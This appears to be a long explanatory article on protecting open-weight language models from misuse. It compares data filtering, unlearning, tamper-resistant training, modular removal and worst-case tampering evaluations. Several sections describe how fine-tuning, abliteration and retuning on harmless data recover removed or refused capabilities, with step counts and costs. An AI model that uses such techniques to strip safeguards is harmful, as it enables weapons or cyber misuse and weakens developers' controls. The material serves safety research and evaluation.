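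OpenAI found no clear effect from filtering the training data of gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two performed about equally well. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

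The results most likely differ because the developers removed different amounts of data. The OpenAI comparison tested the effect of halving the biology data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every document on their subject. A model may well still learn a fact that appears 20 times in its training data instead of 40, so the OpenAI comparison gives little indication of what complete removal would have done.

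The comparison is also less controlled. Anthropic and O'Brien et al. each trained matched models that differed mainly in the filter, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products. If gpt-oss was better at biology for some other reason, that could have hidden the filter's effect.

Filtering may also work less well on larger models. The larger gpt-oss model has roughly 120 billion weights and extensive training in reasoning, so it may be able to work out things that a small model would have to remember. Casper and colleagues leave open whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data, and whether larger models need stricter filters because they learn more from each example.

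Developers disclose too little for outsiders to settle the matter. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, and how it checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies could afford this kind of research but keep their training methods secret for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright.

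### Tests on smaller models since then

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a larger general-purpose model since *Deep Ignorance*. Biderman told Fortune that such work is rare in public research because it is expensive and time-consuming. The experiments that followed in 2026 mostly used smaller models.

The evidence is mixed on how filtering's effect changes as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in Rathi and Radford's tests on models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. It also names two models for biological research whose developers have already used filtering. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins.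 When work on the paper began, nobody had tested how well that protection would withstand fine-tuning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a less encouraging result in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and trained models with between 113 million and about one billion weights. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, a filtered model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and larger models did not need more.

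This result can be reconciled with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The unfiltered models in *DETER* were also small and had trained on much less text, so the filtered models had less to catch up on. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the figure of 300 million tokens applies to filtering in general.

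Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened the filter by using some of the removed documents during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In the largest model, this raised the fine-tuning needed more than 20 times, from about 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, though that is still not much text for a determined attacker to find. In the smallest model, the amount only tripled. General knowledge suffered little, but the largest model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

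O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the unwanted subject. They suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Dangerous text supplied by the user

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that it gets after training. Someone can paste a dangerous document into the conversation or connect the model to a search tool.

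O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But when the researchers combined supplied text with fine-tuning, all the defences failed, even filtering and circuit breaking together.

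They reply that a person who can find the document could read it without a model, so the model adds little. This is fair for their test, since they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. It is less convincing for material that is hard to understand, or for tasks that require combining many sources. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser in their worst-case tests because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improves results on biology risk evaluations. Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to find or that a user wouldn't know to look for.

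For a closed model, the weakness can be useful. A company could train a model without the dangerous material and then let only trusted researchers connect it to a database of that material. A developer that publishes the weights can't control which documents people give the model.

### Skills that attackers and defenders share

Filtering is easier when the danger lies in particular facts that appear in relatively few documents. It is harder for cybersecurity, because defenders need to know how attacks work to stop them, and both attack and defense rely mostly on ordinary programming skills, which no developer would want to remove. Casper and colleagues list hacking and defensive security among the abilities for which it is still unclear whether filtering can work.

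In the Financial Times' examples, a filter might have kept an altered model from answering questions about a poison or a chemical attack. It would have done much less to stop the model from writing code to steal payment-card details, because a model that can write ordinary web software already has most of the necessary skills.

Even in biology, filtering does not perfectly separate dangerous material from harmless material. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to harmless chemistry and biology, and in *DETER*, filtering out medicine also made the models worse at biology. A narrower filter limits this damage but lets more dangerous material through. A developer building a model for medical research may reasonably decide that a strict filter would weaken the model too much.

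### Whether filtering makes a model naive

Filtering does not teach a model to refuse anything, and Ethayarajh worried that it might even leave a model naive about malicious use. The best experimental support for his worry comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025).

Maini and colleagues scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. Each model then received the same refusal training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on maths problems to test whether its refusals would last. The model trained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one trained only on text scored 0 complied with 43.8%. They think the second model did worse because it had never seen unsafe material and so had not learned how to respond to it.

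Adding material back in a different form worked better. The rate fell to 33.6% when the researchers rewrote moderately harmful text to explain its risks. Refusal examples made from the most harmful text lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why such things are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile this with their own results. They suggest that removing documents won't reliably prevent a model from being toxic or going along with harmful requests, because those tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge, whereas technical knowledge depends on particular documents. When they tested some of Maini and colleagues' models, they found that filtering for general harmfulness did not consistently make the models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two groups' models also differed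 in size and training.

There is also some evidence against the worry. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtered models generalised better from refusal training than unfiltered ones. Its filter removed one specific subject, medicine, so it was closer to a weapons filter than the broad filter in *Safety Pretraining* was. Ethayarajh's concern may therefore apply mainly to developers who try to remove everything unpleasant from the data.

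Filtering could leave a model too naive about a dangerous subject to notice a warning sign. This would matter most in the intact model, since abliteration removes the refusals anyway. Developers still need refusal training for everyone who uses the model as released, and they can filter out technical details while keeping text that explains why a subject is dangerous.

### No help for models already released

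Filtering cannot repair a model that a developer has already released, such as Llama 3.3. Better models may eventually make the old one less attractive, but that helps only if the newer open models are filtered too, including those from other companies.

A filtering mistake is expensive to correct even before release. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. A developer that doesn't want to pay for another run can try unlearning on the finished model instead.

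## Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer can still change a finished model in any of three ways before publishing its weights. Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests. Unlearning trains it to lose particular knowledge or abilities, so that it can't give dangerous help even when it complies. Tamper-resistant training tries to make either change hard to undo.

These aims are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same test result. A question about a toxin goes unanswered whether the model refuses to answer or is unable to. The result also doesn't show what the model will do after someone fine-tunes it.

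Unlearning is attractive mainly because it needs little data. A filter has to examine the whole training collection, whereas standard unlearning needs labelled text amounting to less than 0.01% of the pre-training data, according to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 1,600 short passages on the unwanted subject, and up to 1,600 ordinary ones, for each method they tested.

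### Scrambling a model's internal states

Most unlearning methods use a forget set of text on the unwanted subject and a retain set of text on everything else. The simplest method, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Predictions on the forget set can get worse without limit, so this training can wreck the model's ability to write at all.

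Later methods act on the model's internal states instead. As a model reads text, each of its layers turns the words into a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, scrambles those numbers when the text is about the unwanted subject. Its training objective, or loss, has two parts, and training adjusts the weights to make their sum as small as possible:

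$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - r \rVert^2}_{\text{misdirect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2}_{\text{preserve}}$$

*θ* stands for the weights the developer is adjusting and *θ*<sub>0</sub> for the original weights. *h*(*x*) is the model's internal state at a chosen layer when it reads text *x*, and *r* is a vector pointing in a random direction.

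The misdirect term is small when text about the unwanted subject produces an internal state close to *r*. Because *r* is unrelated to the text, the later layers receive little useful information. The preserve term is small when ordinary text produces the same internal state as it did in the original model. Without this term, training could make the misdirect term small by scrambling the internal states for all text. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, is a related method.

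*Representation Noising* (2024) extended the idea to tamper resistance. Its method pushes the model's internal states for harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer, which is meant to leave nothing harmful for later fine-tuning to build on. In the original tests, the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

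### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct approach called TAR. The developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model until the attacks stop working.

The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. It then fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for several steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much of the unwanted ability has come back. Finally it changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process with other attacks. The objective is

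$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(*θ*) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, so the first term measures how well the safeguard survives, averaged over the attacks simulated during training. The second term keeps the model good at ordinary text and its internal states close to what they were. The two λ values set how much each term counts.

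Tamirisa and colleagues approximate a fine-tuning attack as a fixed shift added to the model's weights, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the end of the run may not be feasible. Their results also depended on how they measured whether the safeguard survived. When they rewarded the model for wrong predictions after an attack, it learned to hinder the attacker for only the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its guesses evenly.

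The claims in Tamirisa and colleagues' paper differ between versions. One version reports resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps and tests against 26 simulated attackers, while later critics quote a claim of up to 5,000 steps and 28 attackers. The main results concern unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues also applied the method to refusals, but reported only a marginal benefit.

### What independent tests found

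Both defences date from 2024, and neither has held up well. The most thorough re-test is by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first ran the original attacks, using the original software, on the defended models that the original researchers had released. They changed only two things. They shuffled the training examples, which introduces some chance into each run, and they repeated every attack five times.

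That was enough to break both defences. With representation noising, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three settings. The original TAR paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and a third raised the score on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, to about 45%. In the re-test, all three attacks exceeded 60% in their best run, close to the score before unlearning. The original figures lay within the range of the new runs but did not show how wide that range was. In an appendix, *Representation Noising* acknowledged that the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in a run. Its main results used only one seed, whereas an attacker can keep trying others.

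Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR had seemed to fail. They found that fine-tuning tended to become unstable in its first few steps, which damaged the model before it could relearn much. Small changes to the fine-tuning setup removed most of this protection.

Che and colleagues tested eight methods for removing biology knowledge from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model. The table shows their results for six of the methods. Guessing would score 25% in the biology columns.

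| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after best prompt attack | Biology, after best tampering | MMLU | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
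| PB&J (PullBack & proJect) | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Several of these methods look excellent when tested only with prompts. Representation rerouting reduced the model's accuracy on biology questions to the level of guessing, kept it there under every prompt attack, and did little harm to its other abilities. Tampering then restored nearly all of the lost biology performance. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods.

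TAR is the exception in the table, but its result is not very reassuring. Its model could barely hold a conversation, so the low biology score may partly reflect general damage. Qi and colleagues also recovered far more from a released TAR model by varying the attack. The two groups may not have tested the same copy, because Che and colleagues also trained their own, but the gap illustrates how much a good result can depend on which attacks the testers try.

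Casper and colleagues review this and other work and conclude that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning in independent tests. The defences' inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study of 21 models that the University of Waterloo announced in August 2026, is the largest comparison so far. It covers refusals, not unlearned knowledge. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added experimental defences, including TAR and circuit breaking, so the result applies to some laboratory defences as well as to ordinary commercial models.

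Hossain and colleagues attacked each model in nine ways and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They counted an attack only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The main comparison covered models of up to eight billion weights.

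### Why hidden knowledge comes back quickly

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why a model can seem to have forgotten something and still relearn it almost at once. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method that works on outputs could do better, because the bilingual model now responded to Korean as if it had never seen any.

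Then they fine-tuned both models on Korean, and the bilingual one learned it much faster. Copying had changed its outputs, but much of the machinery for processing Korean was still in its weights. Fine-tuning only had to reconnect that machinery, while the English-only model had to build it from scratch.

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the English-only model in the same way. It ended up with the same behaviour, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The speed of relearning therefore depended on what the weights had contained before the copying. This is also why the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted tampering for much longer than models with defences added afterwards.

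Relearning speed can therefore reveal hidden knowledge, but only when compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that doesn't need a comparison model. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the facts it is supposed to have lost, then asks it about other facts of the same kind that can't be worked out from the first group.

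For example, a developer might try to remove the birthdays of a thousand people from a model. A tester then retrains the model on 800 of them and asks it for the other 200. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the information would do no better than chance. If it gets most of the 200 right, those birthdays must still have been in its weights after the attempted removal.

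When Deeb and Roger applied this test to current unlearning methods, the models regained 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy. They also found that an unlearning method may look stronger when tested on facts taught by fine-tuning than it would against knowledge from pre-training. Some studies use fine-tuned facts because the researchers then know exactly what the model learned, but dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pre-training.

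### How to judge a claim of tamper resistance

The failures above suggest five questions to ask of any new defence.

1. Who attacked the model? A defence's inventors know which attacks they designed it to survive, and they have less reason than a rival to go on looking for one that works. The researchers behind *Representation Noising* did find an attack that beat their own method. They described it in an appendix and left it out of the main results, which covered the conditions in which they could compare it with other methods. A reader of the headline figures alone would have missed it.

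2. How many kinds of tampering did the testers try? Most tests use only fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list several other changes that can impair a model's safeguards, such as deleting some of its weights or merging it with another model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 evaluation, argues that people who run their own copy may not need to touch the weights, because they can manipulate prompts or the model's internal states at much lower cost. A narrow claim can still be honest. Qi and colleagues compare it to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 label certifies that the safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools, and it promises nothing about other tools or a longer attack.

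3. How much does the result depend on the settings? One run is not enough. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared a new defence, BECON, with representation noising under two attacks where the older method had seemed better. In the first run of one attack, representation noising had a harmfulness score of 15.7 and BECON 27.5, where lower is better. Two more runs gave representation noising 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 25. Under the other attack the averages were almost equal, but representation noising again varied far more. This comparison comes from BECON's own inventors, so the first question applies to it too.

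4. What happened to the model's general abilities? TAR lowered Llama 3's score on MMLU from about 66% to 55%, which might seem an acceptable price. But Qi and colleagues found that its score on school maths problems fell from 74% to 5%, and that it often replied with nonsense to questions as innocent as "What is microbiology?" It also answered *more* harmful requests on other subjects, probably because the new training had worn away some of its refusals. The attacker's copy needs the same scrutiny. Hossain and colleagues found that some heavily tampered models comply with everything but have lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous.

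5. What would the resisted steps cost? A number of steps means little until somebody converts it into money and time.

The last question is the one papers answer least often. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in the *Deep Ignorance* tests cost about $200. Those steps took roughly 17 hours, so at the same rate a 500-step attack would cost about $10 and take less than an hour. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

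These figures are for fairly small models. Each step costs more on a larger model, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether larger models also need more steps. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts, suitable data and someone with the skills to do the work. Casper and colleagues think it unclear whether the data would be much of an obstacle. It may not be for defences added after training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR-trained model on papers from the retain set, the harmless material that the developers had wanted the model to keep, and largely restored the biology knowledge it had lost.

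A defence that costs an attacker a few hundred dollars to overcome may stop a casual user from altering the model personally, but not every user has to pay that amount. Tse and colleagues point out that a single altered copy can reach a large number of people.

Researchers are developing better tests. *TamperTest* evaluates a model throughout a fine-tuning attack and combines the results into one score, while most studies evaluate it only at the beginning and the end. That would distinguish a defence that fails gradually from one that fails suddenly at the tenth step. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well safeguards for open-weight models work in the real world among the key gaps in the evidence.

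Researchers continue to propose new defences. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes deceiving the attacker, and other groups have worked on models that break down when someone tries to retrain them for harm. Casper and colleagues suggest applying tamper-resistant training for much longer, or during pre-training, and against a wider range of attacks. They also acknowledge that methods applied after training may have a fundamental limit. Two newer approaches try to avoid that limit by keeping harmful knowledge out of the published weights from the start, or greatly reducing how much they contain.

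### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation means training one model, the student, to copy another's outputs. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. Because the random network had learned to copy the English-only model, Lee and colleagues thought distillation might also make unlearning last.

One method starts with ordinary unlearning, which hides the unwanted ability. The developer then trains a new model with random initial weights (the student) to copy the unlearned model (the teacher). The teacher's outputs demonstrate its other abilities but not the hidden one, so the student has little opportunity to learn it. The developer publishes the student and keeps the teacher private.

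In tests on Korean, and on multiplication and division, the students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The results also depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with RMU had only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on the multiplication and division it was meant to lose. With another method, the teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better.

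Starting from random weights means paying for much of the training again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to discard. With α at zero, the student starts as the unlearned model, and with α and β both at one, it starts as a random network. The student is then trained to match the unlearned model's outputs, which repairs the damage. More damage made the hidden skill harder to recover but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the student was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computing to produce.

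That saving is modest, and it comes from small models and artificial tasks. In a more realistic test, with Google's Gemma 2 (two billion weights) and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, the method again slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 5% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training run. A large developer could test that explanation by using far more text.

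The method makes most sense for a company that already planned to distil a model. The only extra work is the unlearning step, and the smaller model the company publishes may retain much less of the original's knowledge.

### Keeping a capability in a removable module

A developer can also plan for the removal of knowledge before training starts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject and steers training so that each subject's knowledge collects in its own modules. Deleting those modules is then supposed to delete the knowledge.

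Ordinary text trains the main part of the model. When a batch contains virology papers, the virology module switches on and learns from them, while the main part learns from only some of these batches, about half in the principal experiment. A randomly chosen module also switches on during some of the ordinary text, so the main part learns to work with or without it. The developer can then publish the model without the virology module and keep the complete version for users it trusts.

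Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million weights, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the removable subjects. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text. GRAM removed a subject and retained the others about as well as filtering did. It produced five versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs. Fine-tuning recovered much less of the removed knowledge after modules were deleted than after ordinary unlearning.

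Results are reported as a share of normal training, so a score of 0.6 on a removed subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. A filtered model can score this high partly because much of what helps it predict a virology paper is plain English and general science, which it learns from other text.

The most interesting result is that GRAM tolerated missing labels better than filtering did. When only half of the training text was labelled, filtering let the unlabelled sensitive documents through, and the resulting model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The likely reason is an effect that *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the underlying technique, calls absorption. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also takes up most of what the model learns from unlabelled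 virology papers. If this holds up, it would help with the main weakness of a filter, which is that it always misses some documents.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with 50 million to five billion weights. Removal became more effective as the models grew, for both GRAM and filtering. But they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and one of GRAM's results at five billion weights was out of line with the rest.

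Measured against the checklist, GRAM is promising but lightly tested. Its inventors ran the attacks themselves, using only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text, which they describe as a limited adversary. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much against their filtered models. The main part of a GRAM model also learns directly from some of the sensitive text, so a longer attack might recover more from it than from a model that had seen none. GRAM's inventors also measured how well the models predict text, which doesn't establish whether they can answer a dangerous question.

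Roland and colleagues also do not know how later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse requests, would affect the separation. Overlapping subjects are another difficulty. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, so removing it would leave the programming skills that the main part of the model learned from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before an open-weight release, but they have not tried this on a model that people would want to download. They expect that putting GRAM into production would take considerable effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

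## Testing for the worst case and deciding how to release

Google and the person close to Meta both pointed to the evaluations that the two companies run before deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Such an evaluation is useful after somebody removes the model's refusals only if it shows what the altered copy could do.

In a worst-case evaluation, testers alter a copy of the model as a capable adversary would, then measure its dangerous abilities. The result can be very different from that of an ordinary test. As released, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then tested a copy that they had trained to comply and to do better at biology, and it scored above 20%, OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

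Testers have to decide how capable an adversary to imitate. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on other people's tools, skilled developers with modest hardware, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Publishing the weights exposes a model to all of them. Amateurs can also download models that experts have altered, so a developer that worries mainly about amateurs still has reason to test against experts.

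No test can cover everything an adversary might try. Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing would take too much computing, and they list the choice of which alterations to test as an open problem. Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests give tighter upper bounds on what someone could extract from a model, but this slightly overstates what the tests show. They come closer to the worst case than prompting does, but a more skilful attacker may still extract more than the testers did.

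### The gap between intact and altered models

As models grow, dangerous ability and refusal can both increase, in which case a test of the intact model shows little change. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much dangerous ability such a test misses. The paper comes from FAR.AI, the non-profit that also took part in the tests of 21 models, and was published with software that lets developers repeat the measurement on their own models.

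Ideally, they would have asked each model realistic dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. So they measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the results:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model gets right on WMDP, which the filtering studies also used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with. The safety gap is the altered model's result minus the intact model's.

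In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for a model with one billion weights to about 85% for one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from less than 5% in most of the intact models to as much as 95% in the altered ones.

To see the effect on the gap in a simplified case, suppose that every intact model complied with exactly 5% of requests and every altered model with 95%.

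| Model | Accuracy | Intact (5% compliance) | Altered (95% compliance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billion weights | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A developer that tested only the intact models would see almost no difference between the smallest and the largest. The altered models differ considerably, because the largest one knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The main exception was Llama 3.3, which the Financial Times later altered. Even before any alteration, it complied with dangerous requests much more often than other Llama models.

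The measure is crude, partly because guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so a model that knew nothing could still score well above zero if it complied with every request. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous tasks as at harmless questions on related subjects, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger. They tested only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Still, the main finding, that larger models knew more and that their refusals did not remove that knowledge, doesn't depend much on the formula.

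The removal method also affects how capable the altered model remains. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while abliteration barely affected it. This damage did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. A developer that tested only a clumsily altered copy could therefore underestimate the capabilities of a model altered by a more careful adversary.

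Based on this study, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before training starts, when they can still change the model's size or spend more on safety training.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed worst-case evaluation that any company has published for its own open-weight release. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to the "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

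"High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, towards creating a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to modify the model in two ways. First, they trained it to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. Second, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they judged gpt-oss to be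 far from the High level in that category and doubted that a little more training would change that.

They compared the altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though on most tests an existing open model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered model answered written questions well but was much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

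SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing. The paper's summary says that the altered model "underperforms" o3, which fits OpenAI's own tests better than these four. OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a score close to o3's may not have been far below that level.

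Tampering made much less difference in cybersecurity. The altered model did slightly better than the original on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference could be chance. In more realistic exercises on simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in these tests, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. A newer model without those weaknesses could do far better even without tampering, so this result is a poor guide to later releases.

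OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, though OpenAI also considered other evidence.

The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so they probably underestimated what altered copies of those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Other choices had the opposite effect. The researchers used fairly little training data and simple tools, and they did not try putting back the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests were also mostly harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

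OpenAI designed the study, ran most of it and had an interest in releasing the model, so it would be worth having others repeat the work independently. Other companies could still copy the general approach, but few seem to have done so. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an adversary would. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers may overlook dangerous abilities and may have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that only improve results on ordinary tests.

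### What Meta and Google have published

Meta's current policy is considerably better than its earlier one, at least on paper. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) criticized Meta for releasing its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework, which at that time did not commit the company to any public disclosure. In version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta promises a "preparedness report" for every new frontier model, open or closed, describing the risk assessment, the test results and the reasons for the decision. If Meta later publishes the weights of a closed model, it has to update the report.

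The framework covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and losing control of an AI system. Meta rates each model's risk in these areas as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". A high rating means that deploying the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in one of the scenarios Meta has worked out with experts. Meta may then release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

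For open weights, the most important detail is that Meta typically tests a version of the model before adding safeguards, so a model cannot get a low risk rating just because Meta has trained it to refuse. This fixes much of the problem with testing only the intact model. However, a model without safeguards is not necessarily the worst case, because an adversary can also train it to be better at something dangerous. Meta says it considers how a model's abilities might be enhanced and tries to capture the upper bound of the risk.

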